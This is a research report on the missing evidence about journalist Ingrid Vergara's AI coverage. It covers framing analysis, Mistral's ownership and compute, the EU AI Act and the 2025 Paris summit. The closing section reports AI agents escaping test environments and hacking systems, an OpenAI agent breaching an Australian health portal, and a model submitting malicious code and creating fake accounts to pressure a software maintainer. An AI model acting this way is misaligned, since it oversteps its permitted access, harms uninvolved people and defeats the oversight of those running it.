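# Ingrid Vergara's reporting on AI companies and regulation in Le Figaro

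## Who Ingrid Vergara is and where she publishes

Ingrid Vergara is a technology journalist at *Le Figaro*, a French national daily newspaper. Since 2023, technology news in France has included the rise of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds language models; the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their use and risk; and the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that Paris hosted in February 2025.

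What Vergara has written about any of these is harder to establish. A first search in late 2026 found no AI articles under her byline, so there are no dates to give or texts to analyse. It also found no biography, event programme or broadcaster's guest list that gives her exact title, confirms her beat, or records her earlier jobs or any appearance as a moderator or commentator. The search was short and did not cover her author page on the newspaper's site, the AI Act, French AI strategy or the Paris summit, so the lack of results does not show that she has written little.

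*Le Figaro*, founded in 1826, is the oldest national newspaper in France. Google's *Le Figaro* profile ranks it as the second-largest national paper, after *Le Monde*. Its editorial line is centre-right. Its owner is the Dassault group, a family-controlled industrial group that includes the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. Ownership alone is not evidence about what any one reporter writes, and nothing found so far connects the owner to Vergara's articles.

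Marie Visot has been Le Figaro's editor-in-chief for economic news since January 2022, according to *Marie VISOT*, her speaker's biography on the site of the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques. Whether Vergara works for that desk is unclear. A search for her among the conference's speakers brought up only colleagues from the paper.

### What a frame is

The way a journalist presents AI can be described as a frame, meaning what the text selects and stresses. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman set out four parts that a frame can have: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Two reporters can frame the same facts differently. In the invented headline "Brussels ties the hands of Europe's AI start-ups", the problem is that European companies are held back, the cause is regulation, the judgement is that this is unfair or foolish, and the implied remedy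 is to loosen the rules. Another invented headline, "AI start-ups seek exemption from safety rules", could describe the same dispute, but it presents the companies as the problem.

The four parts are less tidy in real *Le Figaro* articles, as one by Vergara's colleague Lucas Mediavilla shows, though it is not evidence of how she writes. *IA : ces champions européens qui s’imposent dans la course* (Mediavilla, 2023) reported on 12 December 2023 that Mistral AI, then about seven months old, had raised €385 million at a valuation approaching €2 billion.

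Europe may fail to turn promising start-ups into world leaders, a problem Mediavilla takes from Jean-Baptiste Bouzige, who runs the French data consultancy Ekimetrics and calls it Europe's Achilles heel. Mediavilla first attributes the problem to funding. By the end of September 2023, investors had put about four and a half times as much into AI in the United States as in Europe, according to the investment fund Atomico, and Mediavilla blames European funders for being too timid about large deals. Even Mistral's largest investment, reportedly up to €200 million, came from an American fund, Andreessen Horowitz. A second cause is that American companies dominate both the cloud services that deliver language models to businesses and the chips that run them.

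After describing the American investment, Mediavilla adds that the founders "fort heureusement" (very fortunately) still control the capital. The moral judgement is easy to miss because it is only two words long. Mediavilla treats European control of the company as good in itself, in keeping with an earlier line about the hopes for a "sovereign" European AI that rest on Mistral's staff.

As a remedy, Mediavilla says European start-ups absolutely must find customers among large European groups, because a company with American investors and only American customers would end up shifting its centre of gravity to the United States. This does not fully address the problem, since the shortage Mediavilla documents most carefully is of capital, and the article offers no remedy for that. On cloud services and chips, it predicts only that Europe will need time to catch up. A frame can be uneven in this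 way, and an analyst who expects to find all four parts will be tempted to invent the missing ones.

### Whose words are whose

Articles under Vergara's byline include headlines, which editors often write, and quotes from people who frequently have a product or view to promote. Any claim about how she frames AI therefore has to rest mainly on what she writes in her own voice, with her choice of sources as weaker evidence.

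The Mistral article shows how much these layers can differ. According to the headline, European champions are already making their mark in the race. In the body, Mediavilla writes more cautiously that the sector has "a few champions in the making" and that Europe has some weapons with which to join the battle. The line under the headline acknowledges that many challenges remain, but someone who coded only the headline would record a success story and might attribute it to a reporter who had written something more guarded.

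Even a quotation can change between the body and the display text. In the body, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, praises French training in mathematics and computer science, which he calls the two prerequisites for "l'IA". The large-type version spells out the abbreviation as "l'intelligence artificielle". The change is harmless, but it shows that someone edited the quotation for display, and Mediavilla may not have been the person who chose it over the article's gloomier remarks.

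Working out who is making a claim within the text takes more care. Mediavilla states as fact that users had downloaded Mistral's first model a million times, but attributes to Mensch ("selon lui") the inference that this proves its quality. A few paragraphs later, Mensch argues for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the next lines state without attribution that such models can match closed ones while consuming less. The text doesn't make clear whether this is the reporter's own finding or Mensch's claim. The fair rule is to count an unattributed claim as the reporter's, because the reporter has vouched for it, and to note where it echoes a source.

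Reporters' own objections count too. Atomico put the number of highly qualified AI professionals of European origin at 120,000, ahead of the United States. Mediavilla reports the figure but immediately discounts it, because many of those people had long worked for companies such as Google and Meta.

The choice of sources is also informative, though less so. The body of the article quotes Mensch six times. The other sources are Bouzige, the head of the German start-up Aleph Alpha, an unnamed employee of an American AI company in Paris, and the European commissioner Thierry Breton. All of them work in business or politics, which is unremarkable for a story about a funding round. It would be notable if the same were true across dozens of a reporter's articles on AI, including those about its dangers.

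### What a sample can support

Without any of Vergara's articles to examine, there is no basis for describing her framing as favourable or critical. Mediavilla's piece is not a substitute, because colleagues choose their own stories and sources, although they share a house style and perhaps an editor. One article would be too little to describe even Mediavilla's work well.

A single bylined article would help a little, since it could show that Vergara had used a certain frame once, on one subject. Showing that she usually does so would require a set of articles chosen without regard to their content, ideally everything she published on AI over a stated period. Search engines do not supply such a set because they favour articles that match the query. A search for "Vergara" with "risques de l'IA", for example, will mostly return articles about risk.

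Small samples are weakest as evidence that she doesn't cover a subject. Suppose ten of her articles, drawn at random from a large body of work, didn't mention catastrophic risk from AI. If a quarter of all her articles mentioned it, a sample of ten would still miss every one of them about 6% of the time, so the sample couldn't confidently rule out a share that large.

The articles would also have to be read to the end, because the opening paragraphs can leave out regulation entirely. The first half of the Mistral piece is mostly good news about the money raised, the talent returning from American companies and the large European groups starting to invest. Only the closing lines mention American dominance in cloud services and chips, and the AI Act, which Breton calls "resolutely pro-business" and about which President Emmanuel Macron had already voiced reservations.

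Counting keywords can mislead. In Mediavilla's article, the head of Aleph Alpha used the phrase "existential danger" because he was worried about his company's survival against OpenAI, a rival that had received more than 10 billion from Microsoft. In debates about AI, the phrase usually refers to the survival of humanity.

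## Mistral, digital sovereignty and the EU AI Act in her reporting

Ten further searches naming Vergara found no article of hers on Mistral, other French AI start-ups, national AI strategy or the AI Act. They also returned nothing from *Le Figaro*'s site, so any such articles may be missing from the search index. *Le Figaro* did report a €100 million partnership between Mistral and the shipping group CMA CGM on 6 April 2025, and a computing deal between Mistral and Microsoft on 21 July 2026. Published citations of both articles omit the reporter's name, so it is unclear whether Vergara wrote either.

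How she frames these subjects therefore remains unknown. The facts that any such article would have to cover are easier to establish. Many concern digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to run essential digital services without depending on foreign suppliers or foreign law. For Mistral, the term can refer to who owns the company, where its computing runs or whose law applies. The answers differ, so a reporter who calls Mistral "sovereign" without saying in which sense makes a claim that is hard to check.

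Mistral also has a commercial interest in digital sovereignty. In a foreword on the company's European policy site, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warns that reliance on foreign technology could bring surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of democratic freedoms. He wants Europe to catch up and lead in AI, and his company sells European AI. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) linked the company's prospects to French and European demand for "sovereign AI".

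Admiring language would reveal little about Vergara in particular, because other journalists use it too. Mediavilla's headline used the word "champions", and *Mistral AI : les défis qui attendent le prodige français* (Cagan, 2024), in the weekly *L'Express*, called the company a French prodigy. In June 2026, *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026), on the news site Atlantico, asked whether Mistral could save Europe. Three headlines are too few to be representative, but they suggest that "champion" is closer to stock vocabulary than to one reporter's judgement.

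### Who owns the company

Mistral has taken foreign money from the start, and its investors have changed as the sums have grown.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million | Lightspeed (US), Eric Schmidt (US), Xavier Niel (France) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | about €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US), Salesforce (US), BNP Paribas (France) |
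| June 2024 | €468 million in equity, €132 million in debt | €5.8 billion | mostly American venture funds |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | about €12 billion | ASML (Netherlands), with €1.3 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | above €21 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

One reason for all this fundraising is the price of hardware. Cagan wrote that training a large language model generally takes at least a thousand specialised graphics cards at €20,000 to €40,000 each, or €20 million to €40 million before electricity and staff. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million for AI, about a fifth of what Mistral raised three months later. Atlantico called the government's sum derisory next to the hundreds of billions committed in the United States.

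American venture funds supplied most of the capital in June 2024, as in the earlier rounds, according to *Mistral AI au sommet de la French Tech* in the technology newsletter Cafetech. The 2025 round moved the balance towards Europe. ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, became the main shareholder with 11%, according to École polytechnique (2025), the engineering school where Mensch and his co-founder Guillaume Lample studied. The figures are consistent, since €1.3 billion for 11% implies a company worth about €11.8 billion.

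ASML's 11% holding in Mistral falls far short of control, however. The American investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and the chipmaker Nvidia added money in the same round, as did Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. A European firm can be the largest single shareholder while American investors together own more. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denied having chosen Mistral for the sake of sovereignty.

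*Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (La Clé Publique, 2026) reported that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, and all of the money bought new shares, those shares make up about 14% of the company. ASML's 11% stake would then have shrunk to roughly 9.4% unless it bought more, and Samsung would have overtaken it by investing about €2 billion. The description "Its largest shareholder, the Dutch firm ASML" was accurate in September 2025 but needs checking in an article written a year later.

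Other figures in this history can also mislead. "Mistral raises €600 million" is a fair headline for June 2024 only if loans count as money raised. In early September 2025, press reports put the coming round at €2 billion, and the company announced €1.7 billion a few days later. A reporter who published the higher figure before the announcement had not necessarily made a mistake, so any check of Vergara's numbers would have to consider what was known when she published them.

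### Where the computing runs

Mistral's data centre plans have strengthened its case for calling itself European. In February 2025 the company announced its own data centre in Essonne, south of Paris, at a cost of several billion euros. Piquard (2025), in the *Le Monde* article *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, quoted the company as saying it wanted to secure its independence. In March 2026 Mistral raised another $830 million for data centres near Paris and in Sweden. That August, it advertised "in-region inference", which means running a model on machines in the customer's own part of the world.

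Reporters described Microsoft's July 2026 deal with Mistral in different ways. In *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that Microsoft was paying for Mistral's expansion without taking new shares, and that this revived old questions about sovereignty. The AFP account that Asharq Al-Awsat published as *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (2026) described Microsoft as a customer that would use Mistral's processors in Europe to develop AI and deliver its own cloud services. The companies disclosed neither the exact price nor the amount of computing power.

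Microsoft can be both Mistral's funder and its customer, because a large customer's commitment helps a supplier to build. Calling Microsoft the funder suggests that a European company depends on American money, while calling it the customer suggests that an American giant needs European infrastructure. *Le Figaro*'s headline of 21 July said Microsoft was signing a deal with Mistral "pour développer ses capacités de calcul européennes", where "ses" leaves it unclear whose European computing capacity will grow.

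La Clé Publique found the Microsoft agreement more revealing than the valuation. Microsoft had long offered Mistral's models on Azure, its cloud service, and would now use Mistral's machines as well. Mistral, founded to build models, had begun to sell computing power, which competitors also need. European customers can't use the processors that Microsoft is using, although the income may pay for more. A data centre in Essonne is on French soil, but Mistral still depends on an American supplier for the critical chips.

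### Whose law applies

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can require a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. A hospital that uses a Mistral model through Microsoft's Azure cloud therefore has an American provider, even though the model is French. If it buys the same service directly from Mistral, on Mistral's own machines, Microsoft is not the provider.

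Share ownership matters less here than the usual argument about investors implies. ASML's minority stake does not put Mistral under Dutch law, and an American fund's stake does not by itself make Mistral an American provider, though a takeover by an American company could.

Customers can go further by running a model themselves, as Mistral has published many open-weight (downloadable) models. Lausson (2026) reported in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts* that the company released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. An organisation that runs Large 4 on its own computers does not have to send its data to Mistral, Microsoft or anyone else.

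It does need powerful computers. Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. The model activates only 52 billion of them at a time, which reduces the computation for each word, but the whole model normally has to stay loaded. Few town halls own such a machine, and any that bought one would probably be buying American chips.

French politicians treat these dependencies as a question of national independence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records that Mensch and Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs and communications, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence on 12 May 2026. Mensch argued that month that France must not become a "vassal state" of the United States, including through foreign AI in its armed forces. There are serious grounds for that worry, but Mensch's company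 would also gain if the state acted on it, and a careful report would mention both.

### The dispute of late 2023

The sharpest dispute over the AI Act concerned general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and include Mistral's large language models. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as recruitment. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also called for binding obligations on the developers of the underlying models.

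France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in a joint paper in November 2023 they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish information about their models but face no penalties at first. The three countries argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

The French government also argued on industrial grounds that a young company with a few dozen employees would have to spend money on lawyers and documentation just as it was trying to catch up with American rivals that could easily afford them. President Emmanuel Macron warned on 11 December, three days after negotiators reached a deal, that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

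Supporters of binding rules replied that the strictest duties would fall on the most capable models, which at the time came from large American companies. They also argued that light rules for Mistral could put a heavier burden on its customers, many of them European start-ups too. A small firm that builds a medical tool on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it. If the developer doesn't have to share any information, the small firm has to answer for faults it had no way of finding.

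Critics also objected that Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022, had a stake in the outcome and privileged access to the people deciding France's position. O had joined Mistral as a "co-founding adviser", which is why some articles call him a co-founder while École polytechnique names only Mensch, Lample and Timothée Lacroix. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives attacked the Parliament's draft. That autumn he and Mensch both sat on the committee advising the French government on generative AI.

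That is a good reason to disclose O's interests whenever he is quoted on the Act, but it does not show that the French argument was wrong or that he caused it. Germany and Italy signed the same paper, and Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect.

None of the articles found shows whether Vergara reported the criticism of Cédric O, the French argument or the reply to it. Mediavilla's piece, published within days of the deal, gives some idea of how narrow the coverage could be, since the two politicians it cited on the Act, Breton and Macron, both judged the law by its effect on companies. In January 2024, when member states had yet to approve the final text, Cagan still listed the Act as the last unknown facing Mistral.

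### The rules in force since August 2026

The compromise kept binding duties and varied them by model. The European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

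The threshold offers a way to test the claim that the strictest rules were never aimed at companies like Mistral. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, the word fragments from which a model learns. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had 7.3 billion parameters and would have needed about 228 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than any developer was using. Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, would reach it at about 32 trillion tokens, which some developers have already used. The reply to France was therefore right about Mistral in 2023, but it may no longer hold for the company's largest model.

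The AI Act exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. Mistral Large 3 was released in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Large 4 has Mistral's own licence, so a headline calling it "open" doesn't establish that it qualifies for the exemption. That depends on how freely others may use, change and redistribute it.

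The Act took effect in stages. The European Commission's *Entrée en vigueur du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) announced its entry into force on 1 August 2024 and said it would both protect fundamental rights and encourage innovation and investment. Duties for new general-purpose models followed a year later. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Because €15 million is more than 3% of any turnover below €500 million, the maximum penalty is proportionally heavier for small developers. This gives the French argument of 2023 some support, although the fines the Commission imposes in practice may be lower than the maximum.

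Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. Systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or credit now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

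The two changes came within a week of each other and are easy to confuse. A report that Brussels had "delayed the AI Act" would be correct for a company selling recruitment software but not for Mistral as a model developer, because its regulator had just gained the power to fine it. Mensch still objects to regulation, and told franceinfo, in *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), that American rivals wanted it to stop others from catching up.

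## The 2025 Paris summit and the risks of AI in her reporting

Mensch objects to regulation partly because of his view of how dangerous AI is, a question that also divided people at the Paris summit in February 2025. Searches turned up no article by Vergara on the summit, on Mensch's remarks about risk or on the AI agents that got out of test environments in 2026.

### From safety to action

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 governments and executives from a handful of AI companies focused on catastrophic risks and how to reduce them. After a second meeting in Seoul, France and India co-chaired the third in Paris, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The name changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and the agenda grew to five themes, covering AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation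 and culture, trust, and global governance. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned after Bletchley, came out twelve days before the Paris meeting, and the organisers placed it under the "trust" theme.

The French foreign ministry's announcement, France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025), focused on "unprecedented opportunities" in health, education and work, but a separate France Diplomatie memo called for ambitious international action on safety. The memo covered both "les risques les plus extrêmes" (the most extreme risks) and "dérives déjà visibles" (abuses already visible), such as fraud and the theft of personal data.

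There was a reasonable case for the wider agenda, because a meeting devoted to catastrophe would have had little time for AI's effects on the environment or inequality. Many of the countries in Paris have no company building advanced models, but all of them have workers and power grids that AI could affect. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the opening session that AI's current trajectory was unsustainable for the environment. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, warned that productivity gains from AI could increase inequality.

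The organisers also wanted investment. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the speech that closed the first day, Macron (2025) said that Europe was back in the race but too slow for investors, and asked the EU to simplify its rules. He began in French and then switched to English, so some of the French quotations in newspapers may be translations.

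Safety researchers objected that the summit did too little about the most serious risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, raised similar concerns. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, was surprised that policymakers didn't seem to grasp how soon powerful systems could arrive.

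Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe. If that is twenty years away, spending one summit on investment does little harm, but if it is three years away, governments that meet about once a year have few chances left to agree on anything. The organisers' case is therefore weakest on the point the researchers thought most urgent, because a wide agenda does not help much if governments have limited time to deal with the gravest item on it.

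An article that quoted only Amodei would make the objection look like one company's position, although Leslie and Tegmark, who had no model to sell, also raised it. An article that relied on official events might omit the objection. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* records a round table on the summit with three invited speakers: Bouverot; Benoît Tabaka, Google France's head of public policy; and Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry's policy planning centre. The speakers included no representative of a union or campaign group and no independent safety researcher.

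### The €109 billion

On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The money was private, and investors had only pledged it, so a headline such as "France invests €109 billion in AI" would mislead anyone who took "France" to mean the state.

Much of the money was also foreign. The United Arab Emirates was to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion for a very large data centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield another €20 billion. Together these make up between 46% and 64% of the total. A reporter could use the total in a story about France's appeal to investors or in one about foreign ownership of the machines on which French AI will run.

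Two French accounts of the announcement differed widely. The technology newsletter Cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* (Billions for AI... and nothing else), contrasted the summit's official purpose, international action for AI in the public interest, with the previous few days in Paris, which it called "une vaste opération de promotion de la France" (a vast operation to promote France). In Entman's terms, the article presents the problem as a summit that served its host, and the cause as the president's office, which stage-managed it.

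Piquard, writing in *Le Monde*, looked at what the investment would require. Data centres were already causing arguments about the capacity of the electricity network around Paris and in Marseille, which had considered a moratorium on new ones. NGOs such as The Shift Project warned that AI could compete for power with electric cars, trams and new factories. Piquard added that investment on this scale risked blurring another of the summit's messages, that AI should be "durable" (sustainable) or "frugale" (frugal), and looked more like a race for power with the United States and China.

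The warning about electricity comes from the organisations that Piquard names. The remark about the blurred message is unattributed, so it counts as Piquard's own. Coding the whole passage as "criticism by campaigners" would miss that.

Macron said France's nuclear power stations could supply the electricity AI companies need. This only partly addresses the concern in Marseille, because delivering the electricity is the harder problem. A country can generate plenty of it and still lack the lines and substations to carry it to a cluster of data centres in one city.

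### The declaration

Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed the summit's final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) opens by mentioning participants from more than 100 countries, which a hurried reporter could mistake for the number of signatories.

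The signatories endorsed AI that is open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy. They also wanted to avoid concentrating the market in a few companies, make AI sustainable and get good results for workers. The text sets out principles without deadlines or penalties, so an article that called it an "agreement to regulate AI" would overstate it.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration, but they had different complaints. The British government said that the text did not go far enough in defining global governance or addressing national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector", though the speech was not a formal explanation of the refusal. An article that reported only the two refusals could lead readers to assume that both governments had the same reason.

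### Sorting the risks

A study of how Vergara treats risk could sort the dangers she mentions into seven kinds: loss of human control, misuse, jobs, false information, copyright, dependence on foreign suppliers, and falling behind because of excessive regulation. The summit shows why sorting them is difficult.

Counting the word "deepfake", which means a fabricated recording of a real person, would group together cases that involve different risks. On 9 February, Macron promoted the summit by posting a set of deepfake videos of himself, a joke that also shows how easily anyone can invent footage of a president. The foreign ministry's memo cites a deepfake scam that cost a Hong Kong company $26 million in February 2024. The scam is fraud and belongs under misuse. An article about Macron's videos belongs under false information only if it treats them as a warning.

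"Extreme risks" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a system that its operators can no longer control, or a person using a system that works as intended to make a weapon. The two risks need different remedies, since better control over the model may not stop the person. A coder should therefore leave the phrase unsorted unless the article explains it.

Some events fit two categories. During the summit, Mistral and Helsing, a European defence company, announced that they would develop models to help soldiers use AI on the battlefield. This is good news for people worried about dependence on American suppliers but may be bad news for those worried about human control of weapons, so the category would depend on whom the reporter called for comment.

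In the seventh category, unlike the other six, the danger is having too little AI or having it too late. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that the biggest risk was missing out. An article built around that remark would turn up in a search for "risque" and be counted as an article about the risks of AI, even if it argued only for faster adoption. Any tally of Vergara's work should therefore report this category separately.

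Newspapers own text that AI developers want for training, so a reporter who covers copyright for *Le Figaro* is writing about a subject in which her employer has a financial interest. A sympathetic account of publishers' complaints could still be accurate, but it would be weaker evidence of her own views than a sympathetic account of, say, translators who fear for their jobs.

French journalists use the conditional to report claims without vouching for them, often with no "according to" nearby. The foreign ministry's memo uses it too when, citing the consultancy Deloitte, it says that generative AI "aurait contribué" (reportedly contributed) to $12 billion of fraud in 2023. In an article, "L'IA menace l'emploi" (AI threatens jobs) would count as the reporter's own judgement, and "L'IA menacerait l'emploi" as somebody else's. A machine translation could turn both into "AI threatens jobs",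 so anyone who analyses Vergara's articles has to work from the French.

### Mensch and the "marketing of fear"

In June 2026, according to franceinfo, Mensch also accused his American rivals of "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear). In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would "solidifier des monopoles" (cement monopolies).

The motive is plausible. Rules can burden small companies more than large ones, as the French government argued in 2023, and a company that warns that its model is dangerous also suggests to customers that it is powerful. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone has exaggerated. Mensch has a motive too, since lighter rules help a company that is trying to catch up. People who think the risks are real can also point to researchers outside the companies, such as Leslie and Tegmark. The profits of OpenAI and Anthropic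 don't explain these researchers' concerns. The charge is a good reason to check the companies' claims against independent evidence, but not to dismiss them.

Mensch's later remarks complicate his position. On 30 September, Rakt's *Le grand coup de Mistral* (2026), on the technology site *Journal du Geek*, reported that he had told the American broadcaster CNBC that some competitors had been negligent about safety. Nine days later, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported that he had played down apocalyptic risks.

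The two statements are compatible if Mensch believes that careless engineering is the real danger and talk of catastrophe is a distraction. But negligence matters only if the systems can do harm, so he can hardly treat all of his rivals' warnings as marketing. Both accusations also suit Mistral commercially, because exaggeration by the Americans would mean Europe needs fewer rules, and carelessness would give customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

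Both autumn articles were mainly about Mistral's competition with American companies, which their headlines said it was about to shake up or catch up with. The remarks on risk accompanied news of a technological leap, so readers would have found a judgement about AI safety in a story about a product, made by the man selling it. If Vergara covered either interview, it would be telling whether she asked anyone else about the risks.

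### The agents that left their tests

AI agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story Reuters also carried, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

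In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Information Age* that November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay fits Mensch's complaint about negligence much better than the theory that American companies advertise danger for profit.

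This makes loss of control something reporters can investigate, with dates, victims and regulators to call, rather than a forecast. But a breach with minor effects is far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't settle the argument about whether one will happen.

The choice of verb would matter in such a story. "L'IA s'est échappée" (the AI escaped) makes the system the cause, while "l'entreprise a laissé sortir son agent" (the company let its agent out) blames the people who ran the test. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so "escaped" would be wrong. But blaming only the testers would be incomplete, because the model attacked just as often when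 the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person.
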